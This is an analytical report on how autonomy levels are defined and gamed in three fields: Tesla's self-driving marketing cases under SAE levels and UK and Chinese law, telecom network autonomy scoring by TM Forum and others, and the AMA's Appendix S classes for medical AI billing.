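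That last reply is weaker than the rest. If the intended product determines the level of a test version, then a statement about the intended product is the right kind of evidence, even if one doubts its sincerity. The argument also depends heavily on one sentence of marketing. The same passage on Tesla's site went on to say that future use without supervision would depend on much greater reliability and on regulators' approval, so a reader could take the sentence as a description of a later car. Widen and Koopman do show that Tesla told customers and the regulator different things about its intentions, and J3016 has no procedure for deciding which to believe.

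Smith answered by giving the system two levels. The aspirational level is what the developer hopes the system will eventually achieve, and the functional level is what the developer assumes it can achieve now. On this view, FSD was functionally a driver assistance system, as Tesla had told the DMV, and aspirationally an automated one, as its name implied. He still concluded that California's testing rules applied, because the state had written them for unfinished systems that need a human driver for safety.

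Smith based this conclusion on the state law's definition of autonomous technology, which refers to the "capability" to drive without a person's control or monitoring. He argued that a system under development may have that capability without being able to drive safely, much as some children can drive a car. He did not rely on the 2021 text of J3016. California's regulations referred to an older version, which lacked the passage about test drivers that Widen and Koopman quoted.

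The critics also disagreed about which rules Tesla was breaking. Smith regarded the customers as test drivers designated by Tesla, so the testing rules applied. Widen and Koopman pointed out that under the DMV's regulations a designee drives the manufacturer's vehicles, and these customers were driving their own. They considered the cars already deployed, which requires a separate and more demanding approval. By September 2021 the number of testers had reportedly grown to about 2,000.

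### Names that suggest a higher level

By classifying its system as Level 2, Tesla avoids California's permits and the accompanying reports, and the driver remains responsible for watching the road. The name "Full Self-Driving" can still attract buyers who want a car that drives itself. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, warns that when manufacturers blur the difference between Level 2 and Level 4, drivers who overestimate the automation may stop supervising it.

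Widen and Koopman had argued that if Tesla meant FSD to be Level 4, it needed approval as an autonomous vehicle, and if not, the name "Full Self-Driving" was misleading. The California DMV eventually pursued the second possibility. In November 2023 it filed accusations over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and over the same sentence about trips with no action required, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

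Early on, Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had waited too long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Tesla also argued that the case violated its right to free speech. An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and sided with the DMV that November, proposing to suspend Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days.

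On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's finding that both names were misleading and violated state law. It reasoned that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla advertised them and still could not. This reasoning is close to Smith's functional level, since it concerns what the cars can do rather than what Tesla hopes to build. The DMV softened the penalty by permanently staying the suspension of the manufacturing licence and giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

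The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reported on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so neither licence would be suspended. Tesla may have given up little by complying. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) noted that Tesla had discontinued Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada in January. Owners who wanted such a feature then had to pay for the FSD software, which Tesla was changing from an $8,000 purchase to a $99-a-month subscription.

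Tesla challenged the ruling in a court filing of 13 February, calling it "factually wrong" and "legally flawed" and asking to regain the use of both names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). Its main argument was that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing clear and repeated statements that they did not make the car autonomous. This is a fair point about people who read the warnings, but it does less to excuse Tesla's statement to the same buyers that the system was designed to need no action from them.

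Buyers have found it harder to act as a group. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court broke up a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims because there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling was about whether the buyers could sue together, not whether the statement was true. A regulator that objects to a product's name doesn't have this difficulty.

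Other firms keep the level number but add to it. Mercedes has used the label "Level 2++" for a system it considers more advanced than other Level 2 systems. The Autopian's *There Is No Such Thing As Level 2 Autonomy* objects that Level 2 describes the need for human supervision, and that a more sophisticated system isn't more Level 2 than another. Wendling also insists that J3016 has no "Level 2-Plus" or any other intermediate level. She expected liability and competitors' complaints to restrain firms that oversold their products, but these mainly threaten a firm that falsely claims Level 3. "Level 2++" is harder to challenge because the number in it is correct.

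Another option is to define "Level 2+" instead of forbidding it. Companies use the label anyway, and a system that handles city streets may need better driver monitoring than one that keeps its lane on a motorway, though J3016 classes both as Level 2. A defined "Level 2+" could have its own monitoring requirements, but it would also give official backing to a label that many buyers probably take to mean "almost self-driving".

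The word "self-driving" causes similar trouble. SAE advises against using it, along with "autonomous" and "robotic". Streetsblog's opinion piece *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) criticises a survey that tested whether drivers knew the "SAE definition of self-driving" and counted answers matching Levels 4 and 5 as correct. The piece calls the question nonsense.

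Chinese carmakers went further and advertised "L2.9" driving. China's industry ministry has now issued mandatory standards, which take effect in January 2027 for Level 2 systems and in July 2027 for Levels 3 and 4. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* predicts that such labels will lose their marketing power. It describes a crash in October 2025 in which a driver using an assistance feature had taken both hands off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The car hit a stalled semi-trailer, killing a family of three.

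The ministry will check manufacturers' safety claims for Level 3 and 4 systems. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* describes an assessment of the company, a review of its safety case (its documented argument that the system is safe) and confirmatory tests. Carmakers, which often used to blame inattentive drivers for crashes, will also bear some legal responsibility for crashes at those levels. These requirements should improve the systems that firms declare as Level 3, but they also give a firm with a borderline system another reason to declare it as Level 2.

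### The UK's alternative: the state decides

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't use SAE's numbered levels. It distinguishes only between vehicles that are legally self-driving and all others. A manufacturer can't classify its own vehicle as self-driving, because the government has to authorise it. To qualify, the maker must have designed the vehicle with the intention that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so safely and legally.

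Intent therefore still matters, but it is no longer enough. Under the Act, a vehicle also travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately, so a car that needs a watchful driver does not qualify, whatever its maker calls it.

Once a vehicle is authorised, a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how it drives. While the feature is engaged, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding that arise from how the car drives. That person must still respond if the car signals them to take over, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

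The Act also covers product names. Ministers can reserve terms such as "self-driving" for authorised vehicles, and a firm commits an offence if it uses a reserved term to market any other vehicle to road users. A separate offence covers marketing likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself without monitoring. If "Full Self-Driving" had been a reserved term, a regulator in Tesla's case would not have had to argue about what it meant.

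The scheme is not yet complete, and the government has aimed to have everything in force in the second half of 2027. Until the authorisation procedure starts, the marketing rules rely on a list of self-driving vehicles under a 2018 Act. The newer Act doesn't require firms to seek authorisation. A manufacturer that would rather leave the driver responsible can sell a very capable system as driver assistance, as long as it doesn't market the car as self-driving.

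## Telecom networks: a level scored task by task

A large phone network can set off more alarms in a day than its control-room staff can read (Telecoms Tech News, 2026), so operators have been letting software run their networks. The industry grades this autonomy from 0 to 5, as SAE does with cars, but it grades each job separately, using scores for individual tasks. An operator can be at Level 4 for saving electricity at its masts and at Level 2 for changing its equipment settings.

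### The job, its tasks and the level

3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks, defines the levels in a document called TS 28.100. In 3GPP's *Concepts and background*, the chapter that introduces them, the level depends on the kind of work (such as maintenance), how much of the network it covers, and who does each task in the workflow. The tasks fall into five categories:

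- **Intent:** turning what the operator or customer wants into instructions, and checking afterwards whether they got it
- **Awareness:** collecting and cleaning data about the network
- **Analysis:** working out what is wrong, or what soon will be, and recommending what to do
- **Decision:** choosing the action
- **Execution:** carrying it out

TM Forum, an industry association of operators and their suppliers, grades "scenarios", each of which combines one operational process with one part of the network. Its usual example is fault management in the radio access network, the masts and equipment that connect phones to the rest of the system. 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* and TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divide the work in the same way:

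| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

3GPP's *Generic autonomous network level* applies this to fault management. Suppose a mast stops carrying calls. At Level 1, software collects some of the alarms and carries out repairs that people have specified. At Level 2, it also follows people's rules to recognise the fault and locate it in the network. At Level 3, it looks for the root cause and can choose the repair for certain faults. At Level 4, it does all of this without help, and in some scenarios it turns a goal, such as keeping outages short, into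 its own rules. At Level 5, it needs no rules from people, although a person may still supervise.

A task marked "both" can be divided between people and software in very different ways, because 3GPP leaves the division to the particular scenario. The label covers everything from software that proposes every repair for an engineer to approve to software that decides 99 cases in 100 alone. 3GPP also gives people final authority at every level, so an engineer's reviewed decision overrides the system's if the two conflict.

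TM Forum's version of the table has an extra row showing where each level applies. Levels 1 to 4 apply to "select scenarios", and only Level 5 applies to all scenarios. Telecoms Tech News points out that press releases rarely include this row.

### From task scores to one number

3GPP has no formula for combining the parts of a network into one level. It calls the overall level only a "comprehensive reflection" of the levels of the parts. Other standards bodies use a weighted average, in which each score *s* is multiplied by a weight *w* and the weights add up to 1:

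level = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

ETSI's *Evaluation of categories for AI application to Networks* (2024), from the European telecom standards institute, applies this formula to five aspects of a system. For decision-making, data collection and analysis, the score depends on the share of the work that the system does:

| Share of the work done by the system | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Less than 50% | 1 |
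| 50–75% | 2 |
| 75–90% | 3 |
| More than 90% | 4 |
| All | 5 |

The score depends on the share of the work a system does, regardless of difficulty. A system that makes the easiest 91% of decisions scores 4, even if the remaining 9% cover every serious outage. ETSI partly guards against this by listing the performance it expects at each level. For example, a Level 4 system that diagnoses the root causes of alarms should be right more than 90% of the time. If a system misses the target for its level, ETSI considers the result unconvincing.

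ETSI admits that the weights are a matter of judgement. For a whole network, it suggests either a plain average of six phases, from planning to optimisation, or a weighted sum. It says the plain average avoids subjective weights but hides the differences between phases. The plain average is also a choice of weights, though, because it counts planning as much as repairs.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has a worked example in its recommendation M.3385. Japan's telecom standards committee adopted the recommendation as TTC's *Intelligence levels evaluation framework of artificial intelligence enhanced telecom operation and management* (2026). The example scores 15 troubleshooting tasks from 1 to 5 and combines them as follows:

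| Category | Weight | Score within the category | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 10% | 2.49 | 0.25 |
| Data collection | 26% | 4.00 | 1.04 |
| Analysis | 48% | 3.60 | 1.73 |
| Decision | 11% | 2.59 | 0.28 |
| Execution | 5% | 3.40 | 0.17 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **3.47** |

Five of the 15 tasks, including deciding whether to go ahead with a repair, score only 2. A plain average would be 3.0, and swapping the weights for analysis and decision would give 3.1. The total is higher mainly because data collection and analysis, where the system does well, have 74% of the weight.

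The ITU derives its weights using the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Experts compare the categories two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other, and a formula turns their answers into weights. A consistency test detects contradictions, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, but not consistent favouritism towards the categories in which an expert's own systems do well.

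The ITU also measures something slightly different from 3GPP, closer to capability than to autonomy. A task that software does automatically scores 2 if the software follows fixed rules, and 4 if it follows flexible rules with the help of AI. A simple script that has run unattended for years would therefore score only 2.

### Average, rounding or minimum

The following example is illustrative and doesn't describe a real operator. An operator's fault management scores 4 for intent, awareness, analysis and execution but only 2 for decision, because an engineer still chooses every repair. The headline depends on the rule for combining the scores:

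| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.6 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest level | 4 |
| Average, rounded down | 3 |
| Lowest score | 2 |
| Weighted average, with decision at 5% | 3.9 |
| Weighted average, with decision at 40% | 3.2 |

Rounding to the nearest level gives a misleading overall level. At Level 4 in the 3GPP table, the system makes the decisions, but this network's system makes none. If the operator cut its night shift because the network was rated "Level 4", repairs would stop until morning.

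The lowest score is the right one for decisions about staffing and safety, because a process that has to run without people stops at the first task that needs a person. It is a poor measure of progress, since the operator could automate its analysis completely and still score 2, and one minor task could hold down the score of an otherwise highly automated job. An average is better for judging whether last year's investment achieved anything. Publishing both would serve both purposes.

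In a real assessment similar to this example, China Mobile (2025) reported a score of 3.6 for fault management in its core network (the central part that routes calls and data) in Guangdong province. People there still had to confirm each repair plan and carry it out. China Mobile didn't round the score up, named these manual steps as a shortcoming, and planned to reach Level 4 in 2027.

### The questionnaire

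TM Forum's scores come from a questionnaire called the Autonomous Network Level Evaluation Tool (ANLET). Operators including AIS, Orange and Telefónica worked on it in early 2024 with suppliers such as Ericsson and Huawei. About two dozen operators then tried it. The first results showed that the questions were not yet good enough for comparing operators, so TM Forum revised them and many of the operators answered again. In the second round, fault management averaged 2.8 in the radio network and 2.5 in the core.

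Each question has a weight and up to four possible answers. One question in the pilot, with a weight of 5%, was about collecting data on radio faults:

- **A:** The system collects the data automatically.
- **B:** People write the rules or templates, and the system then collects the data.
- **C:** People choose which data to collect, and the system then collects it.
- **D:** People use the system to collect the data.

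Some questions also test how well the system works, which SAE's driving levels do not. To get an A for identifying which part of the core network has a fault, software must cover at least 95% of live faults without help, with monthly accuracy above 90%. This mixes capability with autonomy, but it stops an operator from earning a top mark with software that works alone and is often wrong.

The letters alone don't determine the score, because a B can be worth different amounts on different questionnaires. Straight As give 4.0, so these questionnaires can't produce a Level 5. Guangdong had As for seven of its nine fault-management items, and the two Bs had a combined weight of 20%. For the total to be 3.6, the Bs must have been worth about 2 points on average. Guangdong also scored 3.6 for the stability of its core network, even though Bs had 40% of the weight there, so those Bs must have been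 worth about 3.

### Who checks the answers

At first operators graded themselves, and TM Forum warned in 2024 that the overall levels they reported were not truly comparable. In June 2025 it launched a service to check the scores, Autonomous Network Level Assessment Validation (ANLAV). According to TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025), only evaluators who have completed its training may carry out and submit an assessment. TM Forum then reviews the evidence. By the launch, 13 member companies had taken the training, including IBM, which also advises operators on automating their networks.

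The Philippine operator Globe, for example, scored its own radio fault management at 3.41, and TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025) lowered the score to 3.23. The reviewer, a TM Forum employee, mainly objected to the top marks Globe had given itself for intent. Globe had shown an automated chain from alarm to repair ticket, but not that its software could turn a business goal into targets and check whether it had met them.

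The reviewer was generous elsewhere. For power cuts, the reviewer saw no clear evidence that the software selected the best repair, but still allowed an A for producing a repair plan. The reviewer also allowed an A for deciding on the repair, while asking whether Globe had an example of the software comparing its options. For expired security keys, the reviewer allowed an A for the repair plan even though Globe had shown only that the software notifies someone.

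The marks for power cuts strongly affect Globe's total, because Globe weighted each group of faults by its share of repair tickets. External power failures accounted for 42,720 of 63,054 tickets, and their group had 70% of the weight. Globe's table implies that a B for planning or choosing a repair is worth about 2.3 points, compared with 4 for an A. If the reviewer had given Bs for both tasks after a power cut, Globe's total would have been about 3.0.

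Globe also chose which faults to document. Its stated policy was to provide evidence for the most common fault type in each group, but for communications faults it used errors in the link between a mast's radio and its processing equipment (3,701 tickets) instead of antenna feeder errors (4,046 tickets). It had given itself higher grades for the link errors (six As and two Bs) than for the feeder errors (one A, six Bs and a D). For security faults it used expired keys, which had caused no tickets, although unauthorised access attempts had caused 994. The two groups together had only 15% of the weight, so the effect on the total was limited. The reviewer asked for more cases in general but did not object to these choices.

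The check was still worthwhile because it lowered an inflated score and produced a public record detailed enough for an outsider to find its weak points. Car buyers have no comparable record for a manufacturer's claim of Level 2. But TM Forum checked evidence that Globe had selected. A more demanding check would have picked faults at random from the ticket log and examined how the software handled them.

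### What one Level 4 validation covers

NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, and its supplier Ericsson won the country's first Level 4 validation in June 2026. The validated system deals with atmospheric ducting, in which weather bends radio signals and slows customers' connections. Ericsson (2026) describes an AI agent that predicts the loss of speed, finds the cause, and chooses and carries out a correction, which it can reverse if necessary. TM Forum confirmed an A in all eight areas, for a score of 4.0.

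The validation covers service assurance for a single service in NBN Co's fixed wireless network, which reaches 800,000 homes and businesses by radio. It doesn't cover the company's fibre lines, or other work on the wireless network such as planning and upgrades. Ericsson also limits the claim to "the standard operational flow", where no person has to intervene, and gives no figure for how often conditions fall outside that flow. Telecoms Tech News advises readers of such claims to ask how often this happens and who is on duty when it does.

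Such a narrow claim is fine, and it is easier to check than a claim about a whole network. Customers in regional Australia probably care more about their connection in bad weather than about the company's average level. But the claim becomes misleading when people repeat "Level 4" without naming the scenario.

The number of scenarios also makes it easy to be first at something. TM Forum's *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics* counts 17 in the tool. Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET Achieve Level 4 Autonomy Certification from TM Forum* announced a world first for a Danish operator's system that saves energy in the radio network, which cut the energy needed to send a gigabyte by roughly 5% in the part of the network where it ran. TelecomDrive's *DNB, Ericsson secure TM Forum's validation of Level 4 Autonomy* then announced a world first for service assurance in Malaysia.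 Both claims can be true, and the remaining scenarios allow for more.

Telecoms Tech News reports that TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators by June 2026, and counts each one as a scenario that has reached Level 4. The number at Level 4 may be smaller, because TM Forum also validates lower scores, such as Globe's 3.23.

Whole networks are much less autonomous. In a TM Forum survey, 21% of respondents rated themselves at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, based on research with TM Forum, found an average level of 1.9 across network domains. An IBM executive said in 2025 that only 6% of operators claimed a Level 4 network.

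The scores by scenario explain much of the gap. Bain's *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks* analysed results from 45 operators that had used the questionnaire. The consulting firm, which works with TM Forum on the tool, found these averages:

| Scenario | Average score |
|---|---|
| Energy efficiency, service assurance and network optimisation | 3.9 each |
| Fault management | 2.7 |
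| Changing network equipment or settings | 1.9 |

An operator can choose to submit energy saving for scoring and leave network changes for another year, which also makes the trend in scores hard to interpret. Bain reports that the average score of the tested scenarios rose by about 1.1 points to 3.7 between 2024 and 2025. But the 2024 pilot covered only fault management and core network stability, so some of the rise may come from adding scenarios in which operators do well. Repeated tests of the same task are better evidence of progress. For example, the Thai operator AIS went from 3.2 to 3.8 in radio fault management in about a year.

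### Who gains from a high level

In driving, a manufacturer can avoid permits and responsibility by claiming a low level of autonomy. Telecom operators have less reason to understate theirs. ETSI leaves liability for errors with the operator no matter how much the network decides by itself, so claiming a higher level has little downside for the operator and makes good publicity. TM Forum promoted the validation service as a way for early adopters to "tout their competitive edge".

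Suppliers gain too, because each validation helps them sell the same software to other operators. They also help write the scale. TM Forum's Level 4 blueprint lists contributors from operators, equipment makers, software firms, consultancies, a Chinese university and a research institute, but nobody from a group that represents customers. Huawei has 17 names on the list, more than any other company. Several of the blueprint's diagrams still carry the label "Huawei Confidential" or "Huawei Proprietary", including the one with the sample question.

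Huawei's products also appear in the answers. China Mobile's evidence for an A in predicting risks in Guangdong consists largely of what Huawei's software can do. Huawei and its competitor ZTE also sponsored a TM Forum report on Level 4 projects, Ramsay and Alusha's *Autonomous Networks Implementation Guide* (2025). A supplier that helps decide what earns an A has an obvious opportunity to describe something it already sells. None of this proves that Huawei shaped a question to fit its products, and the labels may only mean that its staff did most of the drawing.

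At a TM Forum event in Bangkok in 2024, Qian Bing, a research and development director at China Telecom, predicted that every operator would reach Level 4 by 2025 if they assessed themselves, "unless there's external review", according to TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*. In surveys, few operators claim Level 4 for their whole network. But a survey answer brings an operator no publicity, so it may be a poor test of the prediction. Globe's score was 0.18 too high by TM Forum's reckoning, even though Globe knew that someone would check it.

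Qian also asked what the point of Level 4 or 5 would be if nobody wanted to use the system or it cost too much. He suggested that assessments include whether customers' experience had improved and how many people used a feature. These measures would make it harder to earn a high score with software that exists mainly for the assessment.

TM Forum responds to doubts about its members' role by saying that they learn more by working together. Andy Tiller, one of its executives, argued at the same event that pooling knowledge is the best way to reduce the risk of investing in automation. If operators measure the same job in the same way, an operator that scores 2 can look at how another reached 4. TM Forum plans to package its questionnaires with instructions for building the systems they describe. Bain found a similar benefit inside one Asian operator, where the tool gave engineers, customer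 service staff and suppliers a common language.

This is a good argument for letting operators and suppliers write the questions, since few other people can tell a redundant alarm from a real one. It does less to justify letting their own association check the answers too, because an outside assessor could use the same questionnaire and operators could still learn from one another's results.

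## Medicine: levels that shape payment

Doctors in the United States bill insurers with five-digit codes that each stand for a service. Most of these codes belong to a set called Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association (AMA) owns and updates. Federal rules require insurers and providers to use it. Since January 2022 the set has included a scale for AI, Appendix S. The AMA's CPT Editorial Panel consults the scale when it words a new code, and companies consult it when they apply for one. A high level in telecoms mainly brings publicity, but in medicine the level can affect whether an insurer is paying for a physician's work, for software, or for both.

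### Three classes and three levels

Appendix S sorts software into three classes: assistive software points something out to a physician, augmentative software calculates something new from the data, and autonomous software interprets the data on its own. The panel revised the definitions in May 2026, and the new text takes effect in January 2027. The table compares the 2025 printing of the AMA's *Appendix S* with the revised *CPT Appendix S*. "Physician" includes other qualified health professionals.

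| Class | Original text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysing it; a physician must interpret and report | Provides relevant data without deriving a score, index or category; a physician must interpret and report |
| Augmentative | Analyses or quantifies data to give a clinically meaningful output; a physician must interpret and report | Derives a number or category that differs in kind from the input; a physician may or may not have to work with the software |
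| Autonomous | Interprets data and reaches conclusions with no physician involved at the time | Does the same, and should also give a definitive diagnosis or recommend or start specific treatment |

Autonomous software also has a level, which depends on what is left for the physician to do. The revised levels are:

| Level | What the software does | The physician's part |
|---|---|---|
| I | Recommends a diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
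| II | Recommends treatment that will go ahead by default | Has a reasonable chance to stop it beforehand |
| III | Starts treatment automatically and continues it | Oversees the results and intervenes if necessary |

Suppose a program adjusts a patient's insulin. At Level I, it recommends a new dose, which takes effect only if the physician agrees. At Level II, it sends an alert and changes the dose unless the physician cancels in time. At Level III, it changes the dose by itself, and the physician later reviews several changes to see whether the patient's blood sugar is under control. If the physician is too busy to respond, the old dose stays in place at Level I, but the new one takes effect at Levels II and III.

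"Autonomous" therefore means less here than in driving. A Level I program counts as autonomous because it interprets the data without help, but it can't change a patient's treatment without a physician's consent.

The revision also clarified the upper levels. Under the original text, Level II software initiated its choice and let the physician override it, but it might still have needed a physician to carry the choice out, which made it hard to distinguish from Level I. The original definition of Level III said only that contesting what the software did required a physician to take the initiative. The new text adds a duty to oversee the software and review its performance.

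### Why assistive and augmentative were hard to separate

The original boundary between assistive and augmentative services depended on whether software only detected data or also analysed it. But software can hardly detect anything in a scan without analysing it. In the AMA's 2025 code book, one service listed as assistive uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to assess the risk that the heart is working poorly. Another, listed as augmentative, uses a CT scan to estimate blood flow in the heart's arteries. Both calculate something that the original test doesn't show directly, yet according to the code book's table, assistive services do not analyse data.

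The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that four years of applications showed that companies and reviewers needed a clearer boundary. Physicians also wanted to know when they had to interpret the software's output and when it could stand alone.

The revised text focuses on the software's output, which must be more than a sum, an average or a measurement to count as augmentative. A program that measures the width of an artery on a scan would probably fail this test, while one that estimates how much a narrowing reduces blood flow would pass.

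The output must also be clinically meaningful. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) left this to the judgement of a "prudent physician". The revised text calls for documentation that the output contributes to the patient's care. If the software produces a measure that doctors already use, the company should show that the software's version is equivalent to the existing one, and if the measure is new, that it affects how doctors manage patients.

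This test is better, but it still depends partly on wording. The revised text lists "risk for" as a typical phrase in an assistive output and "risk scores" as a typical augmentative output. The ECG software could use the same calculation to report that a patient is at risk for heart failure or to print a score of 82 out of 100. A company might move its software up a class by displaying the score, although it would then need evidence that the score is useful.

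The phrase "likelihood of" has moved even further. The original text gave the likelihood of disease as an example of an autonomous conclusion, but the revised text lists the phrase under assistive. A product that reports only a likelihood could therefore drop from the highest class to the lowest without any change to its software, and a physician would then have to interpret its output.

Most applicants now aim for the middle class, augmentative. In the AMA's *Proposed Panel Agenda* (2026) for the May meeting, 11 applications described their software as augmentative, and none used the word "assistive" or "autonomous". The AMA's *CPT® Editorial Panel Summary of Panel Actions* (2026) records that the panel accepted codes for analysing slides of pancreatic and prostate cancer. The panel rejected a code for spotting heart attacks on an ECG and another for scoring the risk of cancer from scans,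 though both applicants had called their software augmentative. The summary gives no reasons, so future applicants can't tell whether the codes were rejected because of the class, the evidence or something else.

### From an eye scan to a code

Diabetes can damage the retina, and people may not notice until they start to lose their sight. LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), a program from Digital Diagnostics, screens for this damage. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software analyses the pictures while the patient is there. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to have another test in a year.

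Under the revised text, the program is autonomous. It is more than assistive because it classifies a photograph as disease or no disease, and more than augmentative because it interprets the photograph without a specialist and recommends what to do next. It is probably at Level I, since the clinic's physician still decides whether to refer the patient.

Noridian (2023), a contractor that processes claims for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, lists three codes for this kind of retinal imaging. They differ in who reads the picture:

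- **92227:** clinical staff at another site
- **92228:** a physician or other qualified professional at another site
- **92229:** autonomous software, on the spot

The wording of code 92229 includes the class but not the level. An insurer can tell from the code on a claim that software read the picture, but not whether a physician had to approve the referral.

The panel created 92229 before Appendix S existed, and originally called the analysis "automated". In February 2022 it changed the word to "autonomous". Frank and colleagues explain that "automated" suggests a gain in efficiency. An insurer would have a good reason not to pay separately for a measurement that a hospital's system runs on every scan by default, since nobody may have judged that a particular patient needed it. So the change of word helped to present the software's reading as a medical service in its own right.

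### How far the class affects payment

A code does not guarantee payment. MedPAC (2024), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes coverage and payment as separate steps. To be covered, new software must have authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), belong to a type of care that Medicare is allowed to pay for, and be reasonable and necessary for the patient. Payment then requires a price. Medicare has no national rate for most software used in doctors' offices, and its regional contractors generally decide case by case.

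The class mainly affects what the price includes. Medicare's fee for a service in a doctor's office can cover the costs of running the practice and the physician's work, which is valued by time, skill, effort, judgement and stress. The fee can include physician work if a physician must interpret the software's output. When the software does the interpreting, the fee has to come from practice costs, which are usually calculated from staff time, supplies and equipment.

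This formula didn't suit the eye test, whose main cost is the software. The fullest account of what followed is *AI Assesses CMS Pricing History of 92229* (2026), which an AI model wrote and nobody has verified. By that account, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, assigned the test no physician work. An AMA committee that recommends values to CMS wanted to include a $25 fee for each analysis, but CMS refused to count that as a direct cost of treating the patient. CMS left the price to its contractors for 2021. For 2022 it used the value of a code for adjusting contact lenses, a service with roughly similar costs.

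Payments for the same code and class vary. Several contractors paid $54.51, but the one for Kentucky and Ohio set a lower price, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code*. Norman's *As AI eye exams prove their worth, lessons for future tech emerge* reports that the national rate was then $45.36, while the median rate negotiated by private insurers was $127.81. Alabama Medicaid, the state programme for people on low incomes, pays $28.08 and has covered the test only since October 2023, according to its *New Coverage for procedure code 92229* (2025).

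Medicare does pay about two and a half times as much when autonomous software, rather than remote staff, reads the same kind of picture. PayerPrice's *Rate Benchmarking* lists the 2026 national rate for the autonomous version as $46.76, and its *92227 CPT fee schedule* lists the rate for the staff-read version as $18.71.

But a higher class does not always mean a higher price. MedPAC reports that Medicare spent $8.4 million in 2022 on 8,665 hospital outpatient uses of HeartFlow, the blood-flow estimate that the AMA classes as augmentative. That comes to about $970 per use, roughly 20 times the rate for the autonomous eye test. The two services have different costs and fall under different payment systems, so the gap is weak evidence of what either class is worth.

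The CPT class may not affect payment for hospital inpatients. Medicare pays one amount for the whole stay and sometimes adds a temporary payment for new technology. That extra payment depends on novelty, cost and clinical improvement, not on CPT class. ContaCT, which alerts doctors to suspected strokes on brain scans, brought hospitals $72.4 million in these extra payments in 2022.

A code's category can matter more than its class. Category I codes are permanent and need strong clinical evidence. Category III codes are temporary codes for new services, and most AI codes are in this category. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* notes that they allow the use of a service to be tracked but don't ensure payment. According to *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*, only two machine-learning services had permanent codes at the end of 2024: the autonomous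 eye test and the augmentative blood-flow estimate. An autonomous system that recommends insulin doses had only a temporary code, despite being in the highest class.

The AMA counts 43 codes that the panel has classified under Appendix S for 2021 to 2028, up from one in 2021. This growth is stronger evidence that companies want codes than that doctors use them. Four of the seven software services that Medicare paid for separately in hospital outpatient departments in 2022 had no uses. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined claims for 16 million privately insured adults from 2018 to 2023 and found 14,133 uses of AI software, three-quarters of them for the blood-flow estimate. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had an AI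 eye screening between 2019 and 2023, although the code has existed since 2021.

### Who gains when a physician must interpret the result

Physicians have an interest in requiring a physician to interpret AI output, because it keeps them in charge of decisions and gives them work to bill for. Richard Frank, a member of the CPT panel, told an AMA symposium that a CPT code exists to describe the physician work a service needs (Robeznieks, *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services*). A code for software that replaces that work does not fit this purpose well. Frank and colleagues also argue that complicated AI output can increase a physician's work, which would support paying physicians more when they use it.

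Software companies have mixed interests. If a physician must interpret the output, the physician can still bill for the interpretation and has less reason to resist the software. But Digital Diagnostics sells to clinics that have no eye specialist on hand, so requiring an interpretation would remove its product's main advantage. The assistive class is probably the least attractive to a seller because, under the revised text, assistive software may leave the main service unchanged, and an insurer can reasonably ask why it should pay extra. This may be why so many applicants call their products augmentative.

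Insurers don't want to pay once for the software's analysis and again for a physician's reading of the same scan. With autonomous software, they could avoid the second payment. But if the software mostly replaces cheap readings by staff, or leads to many more tests, it could cost insurers more overall.

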